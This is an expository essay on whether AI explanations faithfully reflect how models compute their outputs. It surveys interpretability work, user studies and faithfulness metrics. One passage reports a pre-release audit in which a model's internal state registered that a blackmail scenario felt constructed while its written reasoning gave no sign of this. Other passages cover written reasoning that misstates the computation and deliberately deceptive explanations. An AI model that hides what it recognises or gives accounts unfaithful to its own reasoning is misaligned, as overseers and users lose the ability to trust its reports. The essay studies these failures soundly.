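# Standards for judging AI explanations offered to non-technical reviewers

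## What makes an explanation faithful, and who has to judge it?

An AI explanation gives a person an account of why an AI system produced a particular output. A bank may send one with a loan refusal, a diagnostic program may show one beside its suggestion, and an AI company may include several in a safety report on a new model. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that produces and tests these explanations. Most people who receive them cannot inspect the system itself. They have only a text or a chart, which can be clear, sensible and convincing but still misdescribe what the system computed.

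A language model's explanation of a two-digit sum illustrates the problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model from the AI company Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, its explanation was that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

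The researchers had also traced the computation. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million components, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern, and followed which components fed into which to produce the answer. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the total, combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what seems to be a memorised table entry that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. The same components were active in the conversation where the model described carrying the 1.

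Separate evidence indicates that the table entry affects the model's output. The same component appeared when the model was completing the year in a journal citation. When the researchers swapped it for the component that handles 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In this kind of test, called an intervention, researchers change an input or an internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should.

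Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, offers a likely reason why a model would add one way and describe another. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such examples to copy.

The tracing also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in reproduces the original model imperfectly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a later study of the same kind of task, notes that there is still no unified account of how language models do basic arithmetic. Later work may well revise the two paths, but the steps that Lindsey and colleagues report do not include carrying a 1.

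### Faithful, plausible, correct, understandable

The standard terms for this gap come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Faithfulness is sometimes called "fidelity" or "truthfulness". The model's account of its addition is very plausible but mostly unfaithful. The model did pair the 6 with the 9, but the traced computation shows no carrying or separate addition of the tens.

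The answer was right, but that doesn't show whether the explanation was faithful. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish two checks that can't replace each other. Checking whether a model is reliable means comparing its predictions with the world, while checking whether an explanation is faithful means comparing the explanation with the model.

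An explanation can be faithful even when the answer it explains is wrong. Suppose a program calls a healthy lung diseased because of a hospital label in the corner of the scan. A faithful explanation would point to the label. It would look absurd, but it would be the most useful thing the doctor could learn about the program. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanation methods to cover a model's wrong outputs as well as they cover its right ones. They also warn against grading explanations by how closely they resemble the reasons a person would give, because that rewards plausibility rather than faithfulness.

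How easy an explanation is to understand is also a separate question. A schoolchild can follow the carried 1, whereas the traced account takes a diagram and some patience. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A tool is supposed to highlight the words a model relied on, but it highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People using the tool will get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the sensible-looking highlights go with the right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model used. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader as three qualities that need separate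 tests. The US standards agency NIST likewise lists an explanation's accuracy and its meaningfulness to the user as separate principles.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a person's opinion of an explanation measures only its plausibility. A reviewer's judgment that an explanation "makes sense" is therefore not evidence that it is faithful to the model. Someone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already have to understand the model, and would not need the explanation. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from another source, usually experiments on the model.

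### Three kinds of explanation

A bank's credit model takes in facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and years at the present address, and computes a score, such as the estimated chance of default. The bank refuses the loan if the score is too high. A feature attribution gives each input factor a number for its part in the output, so debts might count heavily towards refusal and income slightly against it. The factors can also be words in a text or regions of a scan. Sun describes several ways of getting these numbers. One is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Another, LIME, fits a simple formula that imitates the model for cases close to the one being explained. A third, borrowed from game theory, works out what a factor contributes across many combinations of the others. The reader usually sees only a highlighted sentence or a short bar chart. One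 number per factor also doesn't show how factors worked together. In one of Sun's fact-checking examples, the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and separate numbers for single words cannot express that match.

A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it answered as it did. The carried 1 was an example. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, illustrate several forms using a model that predicts from a review whether a customer will buy. The model may write out its reasoning step by step, list the words that mattered most, or state what would have changed its answer. The model writes such a list without anyone measuring the words' influence, so the list is not a feature attribution, though it can look like one. When the reasoning comes before the final answer, researchers call it a chain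 of thought. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when someone asks "why?" afterwards, the model produces its reply through a further computation, which starts from the answer already given and is not guaranteed to involve whatever drove that answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) asks whether training can make explanations reflect what drove the answer.

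Writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't guarantee that it is faithful either. When Claude worked through a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal traces of the intermediate step it had written down. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

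The newest kind of explanation starts from the model's internals. A language model converts words into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and converts the result back into words. An activation is one such list, the model's internal state at one point in its computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to turn activations into English. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original. Anthropic has used these descriptions in safety audits before releasing models. In one simulated test, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer and did not take it. Nothing it wrote suggested that it suspected a test, but the description of its internal state mentioned a scenario that felt constructed.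 In the technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward readable or faithful text, and that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, go further and argue that a sentence may carry enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what that activation does.

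### The people who have to decide

A non-technical reviewer is someone who must accept, question or reject an explanation without being able to inspect the model. Members of this broad group make quite different decisions.

A refused loan applicant has to choose between contesting the decision, correcting a record, and changing something before applying again. If the bank's letter attributes the refusal to debts when the model based it on an error in the address history, the applicant may spend a year paying off debts that didn't cause it. A doctor must decide whether to act on a suggested diagnosis or treatment, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that accepting unfaithful explanations without checking them may lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment and harm patients. A judge may see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with reasons for it, and must decide how much weight to give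 it. Jacovi and Goldberg use this case to argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning and it has legal consequences.

Board members and public officials, by contrast, rarely look at a single output. They read a report on how a model behaved in testing and must decide whether to approve its release or ask for more evidence. The explanations they receive increasingly come from the model's internals, at second or third hand. Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who has read in the press that a method reveals a model's "true thoughts" will treat the method's output as testimony and clear the model if nothing alarming appears.

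Doctors and judges count as non-technical reviewers here because their expertise helps them assess whether an answer is right and whether the stated reasons are good, but not whether those were the model's reasons. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and asked for the single most useful question to put to him. The model chose to ask about chest pain, and wrote that the answer could change the diagnostic approach and reveal a life-threatening condition. A cardiologist could judge whether the question and the rationale were medically sound, but not whether the rationale was faithful. Even the researchers, who had traced the model's computation, could not tell whether it was weighing two diagnoses against each other, or whether the danger to life had influenced its choice.

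The researchers got further in a similar case, where the patient was 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision. Components of the model associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word didn't appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those components, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom that fits a rival diagnosis. An obstetrician reading the original answer might well have guessed that it was based on pre-eclampsia, but only the experiment gave grounds for believing so.

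Professional training may not make people suspicious of misleading explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which such explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. The paper suggests that explanations can mislead because people, including technical users, assume they reflect how the decision was really made, which is what offering an explanation implies among humans.

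### What an explanation may leave out

A faithful explanation can leave things out, and a complete one would be useless to non-technical reviewers. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that every explanation is an approximation and so loses information. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. This raises the question of which losses are harmless, since someone could also defend a false account as "only a simplification".

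Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks for the answer in the sciences, where deliberate distortion is routine. Sullivan applies the philosopher Michael Strevens's principle that a good simplification distorts only what made no difference to the result. The map of the London Underground straightens twisting tunnels. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions have almost no effect on the quantities the law relates. Sullivan contrasts these with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This shortcut put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later had to remove it.

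A faithful explanation can leave out detail, but it cannot name a cause that did not operate. For a model's addition of 36 and 59, "It estimated the size of the total and worked out the last digit separately" is faithful, even though it omits nearly everything that happened inside the model. "It carried the 1" is shorter but unfaithful, because the model did not carry the 1, and simplicity does not excuse that error. Lindsey and colleagues openly rely on the same freedom to omit detail, describing their own diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

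The nitrogen case adds a complication, because the damage there came from something the model left out. A refusal letter might list three factors that counted against the applicant and omit a fourth that tipped the decision. Each statement in it would be true of the computation, but the applicant would misunderstand why the bank refused. So an explanation may leave out detail, but not whatever decided the outcome. Sullivan applies this test to the two leading families of method, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations (statements of the smallest change that would have reversed the output), and finds that both often fall short.

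Some researchers think the emphasis on faithfulness is a mistake. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a design study on detecting fake online reviews, argues that explanations matter through the meaning people take from them, and that users can find an account of a model's internals opaque or arbitrary. That is a fair complaint about much of what the field produces. A faithful explanation does not help an applicant who cannot follow it. But a friendly explanation that names the wrong cause is worse, because it sends the applicant off to fix the wrong thing, and the study accepts that human-friendly stories with only a weak tie to the model fail too. How much detail an explanation needs depends on the decision that rests on it. An applicant may need only the one or two factors that would have changed the result, while a judge may also need to know that some forbidden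 factor played no part.

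## Can people spot an unfaithful explanation by reading it?

Suppose two models both answer that 36 plus 59 is 95 and give identical explanations that describe carrying the 1, but only one of them actually carried it. No reader could tell from the text which explanation is faithful. Reading can help only if unfaithful explanations tend to look different in practice, for instance because they are clumsier or less logical.

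Testing whether people can spot an unfaithful explanation requires giving some people faithful explanations and others unfaithful ones, then comparing their responses. Few researchers have done this, because they would first need to know how the model produced its output. Most have instead varied whether the AI's answer is right, which is easier to control, and counted how often people accept wrong answers. These studies measure how much people rely on AI, but not whether they can spot an unfaithful explanation.

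### When the answer is wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, varied the correctness of the answer and the type of explanation, but not the explanation's faithfulness. They recruited high-school graduates with a basic knowledge of mathematics, physics and chemistry, and gave each eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. The participants, in five groups of 25, judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

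One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

The main measure was false trust, the share of answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. If someone judges ten answers correct and four of them are wrong, their false trust is 40%. This figure depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Someone who judged every answer correct would score 50% in this study, but only 5% with an AI that is wrong one time in twenty. Comparisons therefore make sense only between groups that saw the same mix of right and wrong answers, as these groups did.

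| What people saw | False trust | Accuracy of judgments | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 43.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 41.9% | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

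Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But in their introduction they write the opposite, that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone.

People did accept more answers when they were shown a reasoning trace or a one-sided explanation. Those who saw only the answer judged 57.3% of answers to be correct, compared with 64.5% with the trace and 66.0% with the one-sided explanation. Most of the additional answers people accepted were right. The one-sided explanation also made people somewhat more likely to accept wrong answers, while the trace left that rate almost unchanged.

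These differences are all small for a study of this size. The false trust percentages amount to about 52 mistaken endorsements out of 110 in the answer-only group and about 45 out of 110 in the group that read both sides, a gap that could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that people in every group did only a little better than guessing.

Even so, arguing both sides is promising. Palod and colleagues compare it to peer review, where an editor weighs a paper's merits against its faults, and the group that read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. According to the paper's table, both this format and the summary led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided format as the only one that did so.

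The benefit seems to depend on what the reader already knows. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, judgments were 64.0% accurate when they saw both sides and 47.4% accurate when they saw only the answer. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was lower with both sides (61.5%) than with the answer alone (80.0%), perhaps because some of them abandoned a correct judgment after reading a well-made counterargument. These subgroups are even smaller, so the evidence for this pattern is only suggestive.

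A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for and against R1's answer after R1 had given it, so they don't explain how R1 reached that answer. A reviewer could use them to reject a wrong answer without learning why R1 gave it.

### Explanations against confidence figures

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also varied only whether the answer was right. It compared explanations with a simpler aid, the model's probability for each possible answer. In one experiment, 100 science and engineering students, 20 to a group, worked on ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern in each. The AI's suggestion was wrong on four of the ten. When the suggestion was wrong, students who read a fluent explanation rejected it and found the right panel 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probabilities.

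The first version of the paper, from April 2026, concluded that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the model's errors. Its evidence was a test across all the conditions at once, which doesn't show that any particular two of them differ. The August 2026 revision reports p = .055 for the difference, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and treats the result as only descriptive. Recovery is also a demanding measure, because each puzzle had eight options and a student could rightly doubt the AI but still pick another wrong panel.

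The result reversed when the task was verbal. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and again arranged for the AI to be wrong on four. Students who saw explanations recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities and 27.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Students with explanations also had the highest overall accuracy, 72.5%.

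Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation in words suits a problem in words because both set out an argument. The probabilities were also less useful here because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so a confidence figure can mislead too.

Their smallest experiment, with 27 master's students, separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. The students worked on a visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations, but an earlier study had a similar result. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*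 (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that people could to some extent tell when an AI was right or wrong, and that adding an explanation made no significant difference to this.

### When the explanation is unfaithful

One result from Palod and colleagues bears on faithfulness, although they didn't set out to vary it. They asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI, R1, reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, the highest share of any type, and for 56.5% of the reasoning traces, the lowest. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations independently of what R1 had done. This shows that people's sense of understanding an AI's reasoning is poor evidence that they understand it. It doesn't show that they preferred the less faithful explanation, because the traces may be unfaithful too.

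Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this directly in *Why Would You Suggest That?* They asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. The AI's responses came in eleven styles, including some with no explanation, some with an ordinary explanation, and some with an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make false. When people rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60) and averaged close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked the responses side by side, they put the deliberately false explanations lower.

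Palod and colleagues cite this as a finding that people trust unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones when seen in isolation. That slightly overstates the evidence. Failing to find a difference doesn't show there is none, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they only assumed the ordinary explanations were faithful, so some of the "genuine" ones may have been unfaithful too.

The rankings suggest that people could see something worse about the deliberately false explanations when they could compare them with others. A refused loan applicant, however, gets only one letter and has nothing to compare it with.

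The best-controlled study used a simulated AI, so the researchers knew how faithful each explanation was. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people jagged line graphs that the AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line was full of similar bumps, so people could find the stretch that mattered only from the explanation's highlight. In one group, the highlight covered exactly that stretch. In the other three, the researchers shifted it so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch.

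Participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 new graphs. Guessing would give 50%. The group shown fully faithful highlights averaged 69.0%, and the three groups shown shifted highlights averaged 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%. The gap between the top two groups was inconclusive, but people in the bottom two did clearly worse, and none of them got more than 75% right.

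Participants' sense of understanding fell much less than their prediction accuracy. In the group with fully faithful highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, which predicted barely better than a coin toss, 40% and 37% still agreed. Some people may have sensed that something was wrong, since the share dropped. But people's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted only when the highlights were fully faithful, and even then only modestly. A reviewer's report of having understood was therefore least informative when the explanation was misleading.

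Faithful highlights weren't enough for everyone either. Of the 51 people who had them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions correctly, and others stayed near chance. Eleven of the 23 could not name the pattern the AI used.

The experiment's control makes it informative but also limits it, because a shifted highlight on an abstract graph is a fairly tidy kind of unfaithfulness, and real explanations go wrong in messier ways. Baer and colleagues also did not ask people directly whether the highlights were faithful. They found three earlier experiments that had compared correct explanations with plainly incorrect ones, on bird identification, architectural styles and logic puzzles. Incorrect explanations harmed people's performance in all three. However, participants could notice errors by looking or reasoning for themselves, and the studies measured how well people did the task with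 the AI's help, not how well they understood the AI.

### Do better faithfulness scores help readers?

If readers could recognise and use faithfulness, explanation methods that score higher on it should help them more. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,150 people and six feature-attribution methods for images. Participants studied pictures alongside a model's classifications and maps of the regions that had supposedly mattered. They then had to predict, without maps, how the model would classify new pictures.

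The maps helped in two of the three tasks. One model had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the final round, people who had seen no maps predicted its output 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people who had seen maps from the most useful method. Maps from some methods also helped with a model that classified leaves, but no method's maps helped with a model that often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the model used but not what it detected there, which is little help when the two animals look alike in that part.

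The researchers also scored each method's faithfulness by removing the pixels it ranked as most important and measuring how far the model's score fell. These faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help people. If anything, methods with higher scores helped slightly less. As Baer and colleagues point out, the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, so the comparison can't isolate faithfulness or show that it is useless to readers. But a supplier's high faithfulness score does not guarantee that a non-technical reviewer will understand the model any better.

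As a control, Colin and colleagues showed some participants maps that marked whatever was visually striking in the picture, regardless of the model. These maps were unfaithful by design, and in two of the three tasks people who had them did slightly worse than people who had no map. If those participants had recognised the maps as worthless, they could have ignored them.

Readers of a chain of thought face a similar difficulty. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people each answered 50 questions about a model's written reasoning. One question showed the working for a problem about a man's sprints, up to the step "Each sprint is 60 meters", and asked which of four earlier steps would have changed that one if removed. The wrong options were steps that had no influence, and the researchers avoided trick choices. Still, people's understanding of the reasoning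 did not match the results of tests on the model. A step can look like the reason for the next one just because it comes before it and mentions the same numbers.

### Does expertise help?

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image-recognition models. One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the other two were about butterflies. Each explanation highlighted a region that was either relevant or irrelevant to the task, and included a score from 0 to 1 for its faithfulness to the model. The researchers invented the highlights and scores so that they could pair each kind of highlight with both high and low faithfulness.

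The doctors judged the X-ray models by whether the highlight made medical sense. On a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it), a sensible highlight raised their rating by 1.81 points when faithfulness was high and by 1.11 when it was low. A high faithfulness score raised the rating by 0.82 points when the highlight was sensible and by 0.11 when it wasn't, but neither of these increases was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. One doctor wrote that the highlighted area was "more important than any F value stats", where "F value" meant the faithfulness score.

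Han and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness. Among the students judging X-rays, a high faithfulness score raised trust by just 0.32 and 0.09 points, and neither effect was significant. The only significant effect on laypeople was among the doctors, who counted as laypeople when telling male butterflies from female ones because they had not been trained to do it.

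The researchers told every participant how faithful each explanation was, so the study did not test whether people can detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it. Doctors gave little weight to that information when the explanation matched their medical knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging explanations by how well they fit what the reader already knows. The sample was small and the models were hypothetical, so the results support few conclusions about clinicians in general.

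*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 406 online workers and 27 journalists judged whether news articles were true. Written explanations improved the workers' judgments but not the journalists', and could also lead the workers to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. The study varied only whether the AI was right. People wrote the explanations, partly from material on fact-checking sites such as Snopes, so the explanations did not describe a real computation, faithfully or unfaithfully.

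### What a reader can catch

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate the truth of 20 statements before and after getting feedback from an AI. Explanations that argued for a false conclusion changed people's minds more than honest ones did, but people found an explanation less credible when its conclusion didn't follow from its reasons. This suggests that readers can notice bad arguments. It doesn't show whether they can spot unfaithful explanations, because the study varied the truth of the conclusion and the quality of the logic, not faithfulness.

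Obviously nonsensical explanations can also lower people's trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied faithfulness directly, pairing classifiers with either relatively faithful explanations or random ones. With a classifier of middling accuracy, random explanations lowered trust, while the more faithful ones had no significant effect. With a highly accurate classifier, both kinds lowered trust, and with a very inaccurate one, neither made any difference. Random explanations also tend to look implausible, so people may have been reacting to the implausibility rather than the unfaithfulness.

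A reader can also check an explanation against facts. If a refusal letter cites debts and the applicant has none, the applicant knows there has been a mistake. The letter alone won't show whether the model had the wrong data or the explanation gives the wrong cause, but the applicant has good reason to ask.

Omissions are much harder to catch. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment on bail decisions, reported in *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 participants judged the same model from different accounts of it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model itself trusted it, as did 10% of those who read an explanation that mentioned race and gender. Two other explanations left those factors out, and 70% and 88% of the people who read them trusted the model. The groups were small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is very large. People who read the explanations reacted sensibly to them,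 and most trusted the model unless the explanation said it used race.

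## How is the faithfulness of an explanation tested?

People can rarely tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, so researchers test it by changing something, most often the model's input. If a bank says it refused an application mainly because of a missed payment, the refusal score should fall when researchers delete the missed payment and rerun the model.

These tests apply to feature attributions and to rationales, which name the factors that mattered without giving them numbers. A rationale is often just the top few factors of an attribution. A refusal letter that gives two reasons may be a rationale of this kind.

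### Removing the named factors, or keeping only those

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that researchers still use widely. Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% probability of being positive, and the explanation names three words in it. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability falls when researchers delete those words. If it falls to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.6. Sufficiency measures how much of the probability disappears when they keep only those words. If the three words alone get 80%, sufficiency is 0.1. Writing x for the full input, R for the named factors and s for the model's score for its original answer:

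- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better because sufficiency measures a loss. Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) do in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, so readers have to check the direction before comparing figures. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, when removing the model's supposed reasons raises its score.

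An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "delightful", and either word alone is enough for a high score. An explanation that names only "superb" has excellent sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because "delightful" keeps the score high when "superb" is removed.

Comparing scores on sufficiency and comprehensiveness makes sense only between explanations of similar length. If an explanation named every word in the review, the sufficiency test would keep the whole review and the comprehensiveness test would remove all of it, without telling the reader which words mattered. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over explanations made up of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

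DeYoung and colleagues also report scores for randomly chosen words. On film reviews, words picked by LIME, which imitates the model with a simple formula, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. Sufficiency was 0.093 for LIME and 0.330 for random words. The researchers also tested attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how strongly it draws on each word. These agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match), but their comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129. So the more plausible explanation was less faithful by this measure. The researchers called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

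### A worked refusal

A small credit model, adapted from an example by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, shows how the two measures can conflict. The model computes a refusal score by adding points:

- 4 points if a short credit history and high card utilisation (using most of the card's limit) occur together, and nothing if only one of them does
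- 3 points for a missed payment
- 2.5 points for recent inquiries, the checks that lenders make when someone applies for credit

The applicant has all four factors and scores 9.5. The bank's letter can list two reasons. The tester "removes" a factor by replacing it with a harmless value, such as a long credit history.

| Reasons named in the letter | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with only them | Sufficiency loss (low is good) |
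|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| History and utilisation | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Missed payment and history | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries and history | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7 |

Swapping history for utilisation in either of the last two rows gives the same figures, so the table covers all six possible pairs.

The best letter by comprehensiveness names the missed payment and the short history. Removing both takes away the 3 points for the missed payment and the 4 points for the combination of short history and high utilisation. By sufficiency, only the letters that pair inquiries with history or utilisation score lower than this one. A short history adds nothing without high utilisation, so keeping only the missed payment and the short history preserves just the 3 points for the missed payment. The best letter by sufficiency names the missed payment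 and the inquiries.

The two measures give different reasons because they correspond to different readings of the letter, not because the arithmetic is wrong or anyone doubts how the model works. The missed payment and the history are the right reasons if the letter means "without these, your score would have been much lower", but if it means "these alone account for most of your score", the right reasons are the missed payment and the inquiries.

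A bank might instead give each factor a number and name the two factors with the largest numbers. The game-theory method mentioned earlier calculates these numbers, called Shapley values, by adding the factors one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. The missed payment always adds 3 and the inquiries always add 2.5. The short history adds 4 if high utilisation is already there and 0 if it isn't. Utilisation comes before history in half of the orders, so history gets 2 on average, and by the same reasoning so does utilisation. The four values, 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, add up to 9.5.

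The letter would then name the missed payment and the inquiries. But correcting utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, from 9.5 to 5.5. Correcting the missed payment would lower it by 3, and correcting the inquiries by 2.5. An applicant who followed the letter would work on the two changes that lower the score least.

### Predicting the size of each change

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which factors the explanation names. An attribution also gives numbers, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a way to check those. Their measure, infidelity, treats the attribution as a forecast of how far the score will move when the input changes. The tester makes many changes, compares the forecast with the actual movement each time, squares the error and takes the average:

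- infidelity = average over changes I of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of attribution numbers, I is the change the tester subtracts from the input, and φ · I is the movement the attribution predicts. In the credit example, each factor is either present or absent, so φ · I is the sum of the numbers for the factors removed. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 is perfect.

The credit model has two obvious candidates for φ. The Shapley list assigns 2 to history, 2 to utilisation, 3 to the missed payment and 2.5 to inquiries. The second list records how far the score falls when each factor is removed alone, which gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 in the same order. If the tester removes one factor at a time, the second list predicts every fall correctly, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley list is wrong by 2 each for history and utilisation, which gives an average squared error of 2. If the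 tester instead removes all four factors at once, the Shapley list correctly predicts a fall of 9.5. The second list predicts 13.5 because it counts the joint 4 points twice, and its squared error is 16.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Several well-known attribution methods each achieve the lowest possible infidelity for a particular set of changes. One-at-a-time removal is best when the tester changes one factor at a time, and Shapley values are best for a certain weighted mixture of all combinations. An infidelity figure therefore means little to someone who doesn't know which changes the tester used. A supplier that tests a method with the changes it was designed for will get a flattering result.

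Explanations can also be tested for stability, a different quality from faithfulness. A stable explanation changes little when the input barely changes. An explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but useless, so stability is worth having only in an explanation that already does well on other tests.

### Scrambling the model

The tests so far alter the input and leave the model alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the input the same and altered the model. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, usually a picture in which the pixels that supposedly mattered are brighter. The researchers replaced the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones, which destroyed everything the model had learned. They then produced the map again. If the map looks the same as before, it carries no information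 about what the model learned.

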